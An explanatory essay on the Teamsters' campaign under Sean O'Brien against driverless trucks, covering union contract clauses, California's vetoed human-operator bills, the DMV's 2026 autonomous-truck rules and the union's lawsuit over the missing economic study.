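# The Teamsters under Sean O'Brien on AI, automation and driverless trucks

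## The union, Sean O'Brien and the arrival of driverless trucks

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters is a labor union of about 1.3 million members in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico. Two unions of wagon drivers merged to form it in 1903, and many of its members still drive for a living, delivering parcels or hauling freight between cities. Others sort goods in warehouses, process food, or work for airlines and railroads. The largest group, roughly one Teamster in four, works for United Parcel Service (UPS), where the union represented 340,000 people in 2023, according to *UPS drivers are rolling in dough as union spikes the ball* (Hadero and Ott, 2023).

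Workers join one of the union's more than 330 locals, which elect their own officers, take up members' grievances and belong to regional bodies called joint councils. In California, a state organization called Teamsters California has its own co-chairs and does the union's political work in Sacramento. The national union, with its headquarters in Washington, bargains the largest contracts, but even these leave room for local terms. For example, the Teamsters' *UPS Agreements, 2023-2028* consist of one national agreement and several dozen supplements and riders for particular regions and locals. Locals also take political positions under their own names. *Teamsters Local 696 Endorses Sen. Marshall for Re-Election* (Yeager, 2026) announced a Kansas local's support for a Republican senator. The national union, its state organizations and its locals all take part in the campaign on driverless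 trucks, though not always in the same forum.

Sean O'Brien has been general president since March 2022. He comes from a family of Boston Teamsters, joined Local 25 there in 1991 and became its president in 2006. In 2017 James P. Hoffa, then general president, removed him as the union's lead negotiator with UPS. The 2018 UPS contract took effect even though most of the members who voted had rejected it. O'Brien campaigned for Hoffa's job, promising more militant bargaining. In the 2021 election he defeated Steve Vairma, Hoffa's chosen successor (Decker, 2026).

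O'Brien won a second five-year term in June 2026 with almost no opposition. His only challenger, Richard Hooker Jr. of a Philadelphia local, ran to his left and got votes from 46 of the 1,572 delegates at the union's convention in Las Vegas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teamsters Re-Elect Trump Ally O'Brien as General President* (2026). That was about 3 percent, short of the 5 percent needed to force a vote of the whole membership. *XXXI Teamsters Convention Wrap-Up*, by the reform caucus Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), records that this was the first time since members won the right to vote in 1989 that no challenger reached that threshold. TDU, which supported O'Brien, blames the challengers for not doing the work of getting on the ballot. Members elected the delegates but have not voted on O'Brien directly since 2021.

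At the convention, the leadership boasted most about growth, with 100,000 new members since March 2022, according to *O'Brien-Zuckerman win historic reelection; Teamsters organize 100,000 new members in four years* from BLET, the Teamsters' affiliate for locomotive engineers. Delegates also voted unanimously for a resolution from the union's rail conference saying that railroads should use technology to assist their workers, not to replace them. The union takes much the same position on trucks.

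### Who is in the cab

An autonomous truck has a driving system that can do all of the driving on set routes or in set conditions, though it may still carry a person. A driverless truck is an autonomous truck running with nobody aboard who could take over. The Teamsters' bills would allow autonomous trucks but require a trained person in them.

A human safety operator sits in the vehicle, watches the road and the driving system, and takes control if something goes wrong. A person in the cab can also handle tasks other than driving, such as checking a damaged tire or setting out warning triangles after a breakdown.

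Engineers describe the same difference with a scale of automation from the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system drives without human help within a limited area or set of conditions, and no one needs to be in the vehicle. At Level 5, it could drive anywhere, in any conditions. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, reports that almost no one expects Level 5 soon, and that the truck companies are aiming for Level 4 and would much rather not settle for Level 3. Their reason is largely economic. Companies must still pay a human safety operator, and federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a long rest, while a driverless truck can keep going.

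A human-operator mandate is a law that requires a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles above a set weight. The threshold is usually about 10,000 pounds, measured by the vehicle's weight rating, which is the most it may weigh when loaded. By comparison, a loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, and a driver generally doesn't need a commercial license until the rating passes 26,000. Box trucks and many larger delivery vans, including much of UPS's brown fleet, are rated between 10,000 and 26,000 pounds. Many smaller cargo vans fall just under the threshold. The Teamsters have more members at UPS than anywhere else, so a mandate that covered only the largest trucks would leave out much of the work the union wants to protect.

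### How far driverless freight had got by late 2026

The start-ups Aurora, Kodiak and Waabi lead the field. By the autumn of 2026, all three were confident that their systems were ready for commercial use on a growing scale. Fong, who wants more truck drivers in unions, agrees that the technology is moving into commercial service but expects unanswered questions to slow it, perhaps considerably.

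The early operations were small, and most were in Texas. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in that seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora maintained that its system did not need one. By 2026 it also had a driverless truck built on another manufacturer's model, the International LT. Kodiak's first two driverless trucks carried sand to oil and gas wells over private roads in the Permian Basin of West Texas, where traffic is light and a truck repeats the same trip many times. These operations show that a truck can do paid work with no driver, but they are a very small part of an industry that runs millions of heavy trucks.

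Driverless trucks came later than robotaxis. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, was already operating in ten American metropolitan areas. Fong gives two reasons for the delay. The first is that a taxi service can begin in one welcoming city, as Waymo did in Phoenix, while a long-haul truck crosses state lines and must follow different rules in each state. Texas and Arizona were open early. California remained a major obstacle until April 2026, when it cleared the way for testing, and companies could then start to plan driverless runs between the warehouses of Southern California's Inland Empire and Fort Worth. The second reason is the damage that a heavy truck can do at freeway speed. Fong considers this barrier largely overcome, mainly because of better sensors. Most companies now combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

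A smaller rule had also been an obstacle to driverless trucks. When a truck stops on the shoulder, the driver has to place warning triangles behind it, which a truck without a driver cannot do. The federal Department of Transportation has since allowed autonomous trucks to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead.

Driverless trucks still depend on people. A Level 4 truck requests remote assistance when it encounters a situation it can't handle, and it runs only where its operator has prepared it to run. Unusual situations, which engineers call edge cases, are still a problem. Newer AI models can interpret unfamiliar scenes, but they appeared too slow to be much use in real time. Someone also has to load the trailer, fuel the truck and inspect it before it leaves.

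The commercial pressure to go further is strong. Crashes involving trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year in the United States, and Fong says many small carriers routinely break basic safety rules. Courts have begun to hold freight brokers liable for the carriers they hire; C.H. Robinson, the largest broker, recently lost a case worth $604 million. A federal crackdown on licenses for foreign nationals and stricter English requirements have also removed drivers from the market and pushed up wages. The companies offer a driving system that they say is safer than a person and that reduces the need to recruit drivers. Fong objects that this treats safety as a purely technical matter, when regulation and social investment do more to make roads safe. The objection leaves open whether a good driving system crashes less often than a tired driver.

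### What the union's contracts forbid

The Teamsters first opposed driverless trucks through contract bargaining. In January 2018, under Hoffa, the union presented UPS with 91 pages of demands, including a ban on "driverless trucks, drones, robots, and other driverless technology", according to The Register's *No parcel drones. No robo-trucks* (2018). The union settled for much less in the 2018 contract, which gave it advance notice of new technology and, as Supply Chain Dive reported, a joint committee that would meet at least three times a year to review the company's plans.

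O'Brien's UPS contract, the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), runs from August 2023 to the end of July 2028. The two sides settled the text in July 2023, and members ratified it in August. For the life of the contract, Article 6, Section 4 takes drones, driverless vehicles and platooning (trucks following each other closely under electronic control) out of the general category of technological change. The same sentence sets out what happens if UPS wants to use them, so the clause is not a ban. The company must notify the union's national negotiating committee six months in advance, and it "shall be required to bargain the effects of any such change". If they cannot agree, the matter goes to the national grievance procedure, where a committee with equal numbers from each side hears it. A deadlock there can end in binding arbitration.

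UPS has promised to bargain over "effects", which American labor law treats separately from the decision that causes them. Effects include severance pay, retraining and the order of layoffs. The company does not have to obtain the union's consent to use driverless vans, and if negotiations failed, an arbitrator would probably be setting the terms for introducing the vans after UPS had already decided to use them. The clause therefore gives the union time and a chance to win concessions in return for the change, but no power to veto it.

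Under another paragraph of the section, if a technological change creates new work that replaces or modifies union members' work, union members will do the new work and UPS will train them for it. The wording would support the Teamsters if they argued that helping a stuck truck from a remote desk is a modified form of driving. It would also support UPS if the company replied that driverless vehicles are outside the contract's definition of technological change, so the paragraph does not apply to them.

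O'Brien presented the clause as a clear advance. He told reporters that the contract had previously contained "very loose language" under which "the company could just implement" new technology, according to Supply Chain Dive. But the older text already provided for six months' notice in most cases and for negotiation over the effects of new technology, so the 2023 changes are narrower than he implied. UPS can no longer shorten the notice for driverless vehicles by deciding late. A failure to agree on effects now also goes to the grievance procedure, even if nobody claims that the company broke the contract, which was the question the procedure settled under the earlier clause.

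Critics on the left thought this far too little. The World Socialist Web Site (WSWS, 2023), which is hostile to the union's leadership, wrote that the contract offered "virtually no protections" against job losses from automation. It pointed to robots that UPS was already bringing into its sorting centers, including machines to unload trailers and driverless vehicles to move bulky packages. The criticism has some force, since the six-month rule covers transport, delivery and pickup, and most of this equipment never leaves the building. Under the section's general procedure, which does cover such machines, UPS must give the union written details at least 45 days before a joint meeting and must normally hold that meeting before going ahead.

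The union got a much stronger promise from a smaller employer, ABF Freight, which combines shipments from many customers in each trailer. Its contract runs to the end of June 2028. In a letter printed at the back of the Teamsters' *ABF National Master Freight Agreement* (2024), the company promises not to use autonomous vehicles, or any vehicle that moves freight without a union driver or operator, unless the union agrees in writing. Even then, the technology must not cause layoffs or reduce the total number of union positions. The union's summary for members, Teamsters (2023), describes this as protection against driverless trucks, which is accurate in this case. In the same letter, both sides support technological advancement as a source of growth and competitiveness, and they set up a joint committee to discuss training and new kinds of work.

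Some national freight agreements also ban driverless trucks outright. Law Insider's *No Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces a clause from these agreements, including one with the trucking company YRC Worldwide, that bars the employer from carrying freight on public roads with drones, driverless trucks or remotely steered vehicles. The clause did not save many jobs at YRC, which was later renamed Yellow and shut down in the summer of 2023 for reasons unrelated to automation.

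### Why the union turned to legislation

YRC's end is an extreme example of the limits of a union contract, which binds only the employer that signed it and only for as long as it lasts. Much of American trucking has no union contract, and a non-union carrier that buys driverless trucks does not have to notify the Teamsters or bargain with them. Many other drivers own their trucks and work as independent contractors, so federal labor law gives them no right to bargain collectively.

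Even a strong contract can leave some work unprotected. ABF and the union acknowledge in their agreement that the company often relies on outside firms, many non-union, for local pickup and delivery that both regard as core union work. They blame the difficulty of finding licensed drivers, and to win some of that work back they created a new union job driving box trucks that need no commercial license. The letter on autonomous vehicles restricts what ABF itself may use but does not mention its contractors' trucks.

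Competition from non-union carriers makes the problem worse. If they can run driverless trucks between Texas and California for much less than trucks with drivers, ABF could keep its promise in full and still lose the freight, and its drivers would lose their jobs to a technology their employer never adopted. The company would then have good reason to ask the union to give up the promise at the next negotiation. The ABF and UPS contracts both expire in the summer of 2028, well within O'Brien's second term.

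A human-operator mandate would avoid these difficulties because it would apply to every carrier on a state's roads, union or not, and would not expire with a contract. That breadth also explains the resistance to it, since companies that never agreed to keep a person in the cab would have to pay for one, as would their customers, whether or not the person made the truck safer. The Teamsters first came close to winning a mandate in California, where the legislature passed two such bills and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

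## Two California bills and two vetoes, 2023 and 2024

In January 2023, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, introduced Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) with two other Democrats and a Republican, Tom Lackey. It would have made California the first state to require a human operator in autonomous trucks. The day after the bill was introduced, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles held a public workshop on whether to allow autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Its rules at the time banned them from public roads, even with a person at the wheel. The bill was therefore also about who would decide when these trucks could start running in California.

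In Sacramento, a bill's authors are the legislators who carry it, and its sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes and lobbies for it. The Teamsters sponsored AB 316, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*. An early committee analysis also lists the California Labor Federation and the state board of the Amalgamated Transit Union as co-sponsors.

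### What the bills required

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2023) would have required a human safety operator to be physically inside any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more operating on public roads. The rule covered testing, carrying goods and carrying passengers, so it would have applied to buses as well as trucks. The operator would have needed training in running the vehicle and shutting it off, and would have had to meet the same licensing standards as an ordinary driver of that type of vehicle.

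Amendments in the spring of 2023 added reporting requirements and a process that could end the mandate. Companies testing heavy vehicles would have to report any collision within 10 days. Once a year they would also report their disengagements, the occasions when the driving system shut off because it had failed or because safety required a person to take over. By January 2029, or five years after testing began if that came later, the DMV would report to the legislature on safety and jobs and recommend keeping, changing or removing the mandate. The DMV would have to produce this report only if the legislature funded it. The legislature intended to hold a hearing on the report. The DMV could not permit commercial service without an operator until at least a year after the hearing, and then only with the express authorization of both the legislature and the governor.

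The companies called AB 316 a ban, a word Aguiar-Curry called a "disheartening mischaracterization". The bill would have banned driverless trucks but allowed autonomous trucks with a human operator aboard. It had no expiry date, and the DMV's recommendation would not have been binding, so the mandate would have stayed in place unless the legislature acted to end it.

Aguiar-Curry brought the proposal back in February 2024 as AB 2286. It kept the same weight threshold, definition of an operator and steps for ending the mandate. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2286* (2024) moved the earliest deadline for the DMV's report to 2030. More importantly, it would have required companies to keep reporting crashes and disengagements after they moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

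San Francisco's experience with robotaxis explains the change. The DMV required disengagement reports only for vehicles on testing permits, so the city learned about many failures of commercial robotaxis from 911 calls. A companion bill, AB 3061 by Assemblymember Matt Haney, would have required manufacturers of autonomous vehicles, whatever the vehicle's size, to report collisions, traffic violations, disengagements, and assaults on passengers or safety drivers. The Teamsters promoted the two bills together as the California Automotive Regulatory Standards (CARS) Package.

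### The campaign for Newsom's signature

AB 316 passed the Assembly 69 to 4 in May 2023 and the Senate 36 to 2 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The union repeatedly said that more than 90 percent of the legislature had voted for it. In fact, 87.5 percent of all 120 members had, or about 95 percent of those who voted. Both shares were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

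By then Newsom's administration opposed the bill. Dee Dee Myers, who directed the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, wrote to Aguiar-Curry in August that it could damage the state's competitiveness. DMV director Steve Gordon wrote that the bill would "not increase safety" and would discourage technology intended to make roads safer. Pluribus News' *Autonomous trucking's future faces test in California* reported that more than 70 business groups and other organizations, including the World Blind Union, asked for a veto.

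The Teamsters answered with rallies. More than a dozen of their tractor-trailers drove from Los Angeles to Sacramento for a march on the Capitol on September 19. The Teamsters (2023) counted thousands of marchers, while KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported hundreds. O'Brien warned Newsom against taking on the union's 1.2 million members: "Put your helmet on and buckle in your chinstrap." The union's press release quotes him as daring Newsom to "sign" the bill, an evident slip that FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* corrected to "veto". Chris Griswold, leader of the union's Southern California joint council, told the crowd that Teamsters never forget and never forgive.

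The industry lobbied less publicly. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, compiled companies' lobbying disclosures for 2023 in an article that 404 Media republished as *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association had spent $90,000 by September, Waymo $80,000, Aurora $75,000, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group $56,000 and Daimler's truck business $32,000. These sums total $333,000, but several also paid for lobbying on other matters. The Leadership Group's spending, for example, covered nearly two dozen other bills.

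The same group bought Myers and a colleague a $263 dinner in May 2023, while the bill was before the Assembly. Myers's office replied that it had met people on both sides and opposed the bill to encourage innovation and jobs. The office exists to attract business, so it would probably have opposed the bill without the dinner. The Lever's figures cover only the industry, but the Teamsters also spent money lobbying for AB 316, a union representative told Orange County Coast.

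### Who paid for the polls

The union's claim of public support rests mainly on a survey of 1,007 likely voters in August 2023. Metz and Del Puppo (2023), in *California Voter Attitudes Toward AB 316*, found that 73 percent supported the bill and about 20 percent opposed it. Support was still 69 percent after respondents heard criticisms. Only 25 percent felt comfortable sharing the road with driverless vehicles, but 69 percent did when a human safety operator was aboard.

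Metz and Del Puppo, of the polling firm FM3, addressed their memo to "interested parties" and did not name a client. The Teamsters host it on their website, which suggests a connection but does not establish that they paid for it. The union's press release, *New Poll Shows Californians Overwhelmingly Side with Union Over Governor* (2023), overstated the result by putting support at 70 percent or more across parties, regions and every other group. In the memo, support was 64 percent among Republicans and 68 percent in the counties around Los Angeles.

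A second poll, by Tulchin Research, accompanied the union's March 2025 endorsement of a later bill and found 79 percent support for requiring an operator in any self-driving truck or delivery vehicle. The union's announcement, reprinted by Air Freight News as *Teamsters endorse autonomous vehicle bill AB 33* (2025), did not name the poll's client either. The polls are good evidence that Californians support having a person in the cab, but voters are in no position to judge whether that person prevents crashes.

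### The two vetoes

Newsom vetoed AB 316 on September 22, 2023, three days after the march, arguing mainly that the state did not need it. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) noted that the legislature had given the DMV authority over autonomous vehicles in 2012, and that the department could suspend or revoke permits and was already preparing new rules. He also promised that the state's labor agency would work with interested groups in 2024 on ways to soften the effect on jobs.

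Newsom was right about the law, which even allows the DMV to require a driver in the seat if it finds one necessary for safety. But many legislators supported AB 316 because they did not trust the DMV to use its powers. An Assembly staff analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316*, found that as of March 2023 the DMV had never suspended or revoked a permit because of how a vehicle drove. Its only suspension was for a company's failure to promptly report traffic tickets that some test drivers had received in their own cars. Newsom, who had appointed Gordon to run the department, said he had "great confidence" in him and his team.

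The union treated the veto as a question of Newsom's loyalty to labor. When he rejected unemployment benefits for striking workers about a week later, the Teamsters (2023) condemned both decisions and, in the headline, told him to work for "Working People, Not Wall Street". In another statement that month, the Teamsters (2023) said that a pro-union governor should not stand with labor only "when it's convenient". Neither statement addressed his argument that the DMV already had the necessary authority. The legislature, which had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979, let the deadline to override this one pass in March 2024.

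AB 2286 and AB 3061 reached Newsom that summer. The Teamsters (2024) reported that the Assembly passed them 31 to 3 and 30 to 7, although those totals fit the 40-member Senate. Newsom vetoed both.

In his second message, Newsom (2024) added an argument about competition. He said that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He also cited draft DMV rules, which he had only promised a year earlier. The rules would limit the vehicles to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour and move companies toward driverless operation in stages. Newsom said his office had offered several rounds of amendments to AB 2286, without success. His message does not describe the amendments, so it is hard to judge how close the two sides came to a compromise.

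In reply, the two Teamsters joint councils that cover California said that rules without a mandate served only "a handful of billionaires in the tech industry". They promised to keep fighting in the legislature, in court, at city councils and regulatory hearings, and at the ballot box.

### Would a person in the cab make trucks safer?

Aguiar-Curry told a Senate committee that there was no reason to expect driverless trucks to do better than San Francisco's robotaxis, and that they would do more damage. Trucks "weigh an extra 76,000 pounds" and drive much faster, she said, according to Transport Topics' *Driverless Trucks Face Regulatory Opposition in California*. A loaded tractor-trailer carries about 20 times the energy of a two-ton car at the same speed, and 83 percent of the people who died in large-truck crashes in 2020 were outside the truck. But weight makes a crash worse whether a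 person or a computer is driving, so the argument for a human operator depends on how often the driving system fails and whether a person aboard could do anything about it.

The robotaxi record lends some support to the second point. The League of California Cities, which backed AB 2286, cited 92 incidents reported by San Francisco officials over seven months. Cars stopped in traffic lanes, sometimes for hours, and blocked emergency vehicles. A person in the driver's seat could have moved most of them. These failures happened at low speed on city streets. Trucks on a freeway would meet fewer such situations, but one that stopped in a lane would be far more dangerous.

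In a worse case in October 2023, less than two weeks after the first veto, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. A person in the car would very likely have known she was there. The DMV suspended Cruise about three weeks later, after learning that the company had not shown it the whole video, according to the committee analysis in CalMatters' *AB 2286*. Supporters of the second bill used the case to argue that the DMV acted too slowly.

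Trucks are involved in about 5,000 deaths a year, and the industry argues that human drivers are more dangerous than driverless trucks because people get tired and distracted. Companies often cite a federal figure that human error causes 94 percent of collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimates that vehicles that perceive better than people and never become incapacitated would prevent only about a third of those. To avoid the rest, a company would have to program its vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

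The figures for trucks also weaken the claim that replacing the driver would prevent most of the deaths. For 63 percent of the large trucks in fatal crashes in 2020, the critical event was another vehicle, a person, an animal or an object in the truck's lane or entering it. Investigators recorded a driver-related factor, such as speeding, for 32 percent of the truck drivers, compared with 55 percent of the car drivers. By braking faster than a person, a driving system could still prevent some crashes that other people cause. But automatic emergency braking can prevent some of those crashes with the driver still in the cab, and Assembly staff cited a federal study in which it cut crashes by about half.

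The record of driverless trucks does not yet show whether they are safer than trucks with drivers. Their first commercial runs on public highways began only in 2025, and claims about their safety rest largely on the companies' own data. Fatal crashes are also too rare to reveal much about the safety of a small fleet. American trucks drive roughly 300 billion miles a year, so 5,000 deaths a year is about one for every 60 million miles. If driverless trucks were as dangerous as other trucks, they would have a good chance of covering several million miles without killing anyone. They would need to drive about 180 million miles without a death to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was lower.

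One truck averaging 1,000 miles a day would take almost 500 years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 100 would take about five. The early driverless fleets were much smaller, and a system could have a clean record over only a few million miles whether it was much safer than a human driver or somewhat worse. A single fatal crash wouldn't show which it was either.

Less serious crashes can provide an answer sooner. Trucks and buses were in 108,000 injury crashes in 2020, or about one for every three million miles, so roughly eight million miles without one would start to be informative. Even then, driverless trucks would have to be compared with human drivers on the same roads and in the same weather, because companies choose where the trucks run. The California bills would have improved the evidence on crashes and disengagements, but they did not list miles driven among the things companies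 had to report. Because an operator would always have been aboard, the DMV would also have had to judge how the trucks would perform alone from trips on which a person could step in.

The mandate also rests on an untested assumption that someone watching a driving system will notice a failure in time. People are bad at this kind of monitoring. In experiments in the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. A freight run lasts much longer than that, and as the system improves, the operator has less to do and less reason to pay attention. At 65 miles per hour, a truck travels almost 500 feet during a five-second lapse in attention.

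Assembly staff cited a death in Tempe, Arizona, as a reason to doubt autonomous vehicles. But the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian there in 2018 had a human safety operator behind the wheel, and federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. The crash shows that having an operator aboard doesn't always prevent a death, though one crash can't show how often operators fail.

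An operator is likely to be more useful when there are minutes to act instead of seconds. A person can move a stalled truck, talk to the police, or put out a small fire with the extinguisher that truck drivers must carry. The Teamsters' safety case is most convincing in these situations. These tasks do not require constant attention to the road, though, and a company might reply that roadside crews could handle many of them, if less quickly.

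### AB 33, the successor

Aguiar-Curry's next bill, AB 33, dropped the weight threshold. It would have barred autonomous vehicles without a human safety operator from delivering commercial goods to homes, or to businesses for their own use or for retail sale. The bill would have covered the smaller delivery vans that AB 316 left out, including vehicles light enough that the DMV could already permit them to operate without a driver. It probably would not have covered runs between distribution centers, the kind of work driverless trucks were starting with.

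The bill changed considerably in the legislature, as the versions in CalMatters' *AB 33* show. An early draft exempted restaurant meals, but Aguiar-Curry removed that exemption in April 2025. The final version, from June 2025, set fines of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one, and let the DMV suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit for repeated violations. As in the earlier bills, the DMV would report on safety and jobs, now with a deadline of 2031 at the earliest, and commercial service without an operator would need a new law.

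The Assembly passed AB 33 by 57 to 7 in May 2025, with 12 fewer votes in favor than AB 316 had received. The bill cleared its Senate committees by the end of August. On September 9, Senator Lena Gonzalez had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a floor vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33*. Gonzalez had voted for AB 33 in committee and had presented AB 316 to the full Senate two years earlier, so the bill's supporters probably chose to set it aside. CalMatters lists no later action on AB 33, so it apparently never got a full Senate vote.

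## California's 2026 truck rules, the lawsuit and the next governor

Newsom's DMV was writing rules that would let heavy autonomous trucks run without a person on board while he was vetoing bills to require one. The DMV released a first draft on August 30, 2024, the day after the legislature passed AB 2286. In a Teamsters statement, O'Brien called the draft "a slap in the face to the legislators" who had voted for the bill. The state's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, spoke of new jobs and opportunities for transportation workers, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

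The California DMV then formally proposed the rules in April 2025, in its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025). It held a public hearing that June, revised the text in December and again in January, and took written comments each time. It adopted the rules on April 28, 2026. According to the Teamsters, Teamsters California co-chairs Victor Mineros and Peter Finn responded that the department was making major policy "behind closed doors" and that the decision belonged to the legislature.

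The first complaint is hard to reconcile with 20 months of drafts, hearings and comment periods. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* quotes an industry executive who gave the state credit for listening, and the companies did get much of what they asked for. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped a requirement to list every route after commenters called it burdensome. It also replaced disengagement reports, which AB 2286 would have extended to commercial service, with a narrower report on system failures. The Teamsters had the same opportunities to comment, but they wanted a human-operator mandate, which the DMV was not offering.

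### Three permits and a million test miles

A company must get three permits in order. The first allows testing with a human safety operator, whom the DMV calls a test driver, behind the wheel. After 500,000 test miles, the company can apply to test driverless trucks. After another 500,000, it can apply for a deployment permit, which allows full commercial service. The 2025 proposal let companies charge for carrying freight during testing.

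Companies can drive most of the miles outside California. The proposal let them drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase in other states. The final rules still give credit for out-of-state miles if the roads, speeds and climate are the same as or comparable to those on the planned California routes. Scott Moura, a Berkeley transportation researcher, told an Assembly hearing in June 2026 that Texas offered the strongest example of operating experience. But Moura's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) also lists what makes California different, including dense urban freight corridors and major ports. The value of the Texas miles will therefore depend on how strictly the DMV interprets "comparable".

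Five trucks averaging 400 miles a day would cover 100,000 miles in 50 days, so the mileage requirement should not delay an established company for long. A million miles is far too few to show whether a driverless truck has a lower death rate than a human driver. The DMV's decision will depend heavily on the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the conditions it will run in.

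Before going driverless, a company must describe its safety case to the DMV. The description has to cover equipment failures, mistakes the system could make while working as designed, cybersecurity, day-to-day operations and the particular risks of machine learning. The company chooses which engineering standards to apply and explains how its evidence supports its conclusions, but does not have to hand over all the evidence. The DMV can bring in outside experts and ask for more information. It dropped a proposal to make companies report important changes to the safety case within ten business days.

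The new failure reports have a similar weakness. They may miss cases in which a person corrected a poor decision by a system that was working normally, because companies now report a takeover only when a malfunction or loss of performance has kept the system from driving reliably. The old disengagement reports also included takeovers that the person aboard made as a precaution. The DMV considers the old figures uninformative, and Moura calls the new measures more informative. But companies must also report hard braking, crashes, vehicles stuck in traffic lanes and miles traveled. The vetoed bills did not include mileage, which is essential for calculating crash rates.

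The rules also bar driverless trucks from moving household goods or carrying oversize loads, bulk liquids or hazardous materials that require a warning placard. On local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, they may travel only by a direct route between freight facilities or other non-residential sites. Most residential streets in California have a 25-mile-per-hour limit, so the larger UPS vans could not make home deliveries without a driver. The final rules are still looser than the 2024 draft, with its 50-mile-per-hour minimum.

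The California DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, routes, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending its permit, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police can issue notices when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law, and companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. These rules apply to robotaxis as well as trucks.

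Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits in August 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Kodiak soon had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its Mountain View office. Each truck must have a human safety operator behind the wheel, so for now the trucks meet the central demand of the Teamsters' bills. The union objects to the next two permits.

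### The lawsuit

Teamsters California sued on August 5, 2026, days before the DMV issued those permits. Its petition in Alameda County Superior Court asks a judge to set the rules aside, bar the DMV from enforcing them and declare that they needed a fuller economic study. It also argues that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists. The other respondents are the state's transportation and finance agencies and the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new regulations, according to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*.

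The union's main claim is that the DMV skipped a required economic study. When a regulation's economic impact exceeds $50 million in the first year, the agency must prepare a standardized regulatory impact assessment. The assessment details the costs, benefits and alternatives, and the Department of Finance reviews it before the agency adopts the rule. The DMV estimated the cost to businesses at $5.8 million and did not prepare an assessment. The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs and almost $576 million in total, according to Riquelmy's report on the complaint, *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

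The estimates are so far apart because they measure different things. The DMV estimated that manufacturers would spend $5.8 million in the first year, and $6.8 million in later years, to comply with the new data-reporting requirements. Its estimate leaves out the cost of entering the California market, such as buying a truck or leasing a depot.

The union counts the investment that the rules would attract in buildings, autonomous trucks, test drivers and service technicians, then doubles the total to include indirect effects such as extra business for suppliers. A multiplier of two is plausible for money that stays in California but too high for a truck built in another state. The direct figure also looks high for a first year in which, by mid-August, two companies had permits and one of them was running a handful of trucks. Still, if each dollar of investment does produce another dollar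 of indirect effects, $25 million in direct spending, less than a tenth of the union's estimate, would bring the total to the $50 million threshold.

### Does voluntary investment count?

The state could argue that none of this spending is a cost of the rules. Nobody has to build an autonomous truck depot in Fresno, and a company will build one only if it expects to profit. If voluntary investment counted, almost any rule that opened a large market would need a major study, even if complying with it cost very little. Without the rules, companies might also have invested some of the money in ordinary trucks in California.

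The union has the better argument on this point. The threshold in state law is based on "economic impact", which is broader than the cost of compliance. The finance department's regulations include benefits and indirect effects, and they do not let an agency subtract benefits from costs to stay below $50 million. Lifting the ban on heavy autonomous vehicles was a main purpose of the rules, and the DMV described them as "opening the California market" in its announcement. An estimate that covers only paperwork leaves out the economic impact of opening that market.

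That does not make $288 million the right number. The statute leaves the estimate to the agency, so a judge would probably ask whether the DMV had a reasonable basis for its figure rather than calculate a new one. The DMV's best defense may be that the investment would come slowly, since every company must start by testing with a person aboard. This would also help explain the DMV's finding, as the complaint describes it, that the rules were unlikely to eliminate jobs in California, because companies would hire test drivers and technicians before anyone lost a driving job. The defense is much weaker for what happens after the third permit.

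### Is repeal too much to ask?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, concedes that the union "may have merit" on the missing study but objects to full repeal as the remedy. Its *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) argues that repeal would put California even further behind in adopting a promising technology. The institute points out that the early Teamsters responded to the automobile by recruiting and retraining drivers, but the comparison is limited because a motor truck still needed a driver.

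R Street is wrong to suggest that the union is not interested in the study. A declaration that the rules are a major regulation would force the DMV to do the study before adopting them again. The Teamsters also openly call driverless trucks "an existential threat" to their members' livelihoods, so R Street is wrong that the union's safety language hides a concern about jobs.

The objection to full repeal is stronger. A return to the old ban would stop even tests with a person at the wheel, which AB 316 and AB 2286 would have allowed. It could also remove the new police notices and reporting requirements for robotaxis, although a 2024 law would preserve some of them. The union would give up oversight it has long asked for, at least until the DMV adopted new rules.

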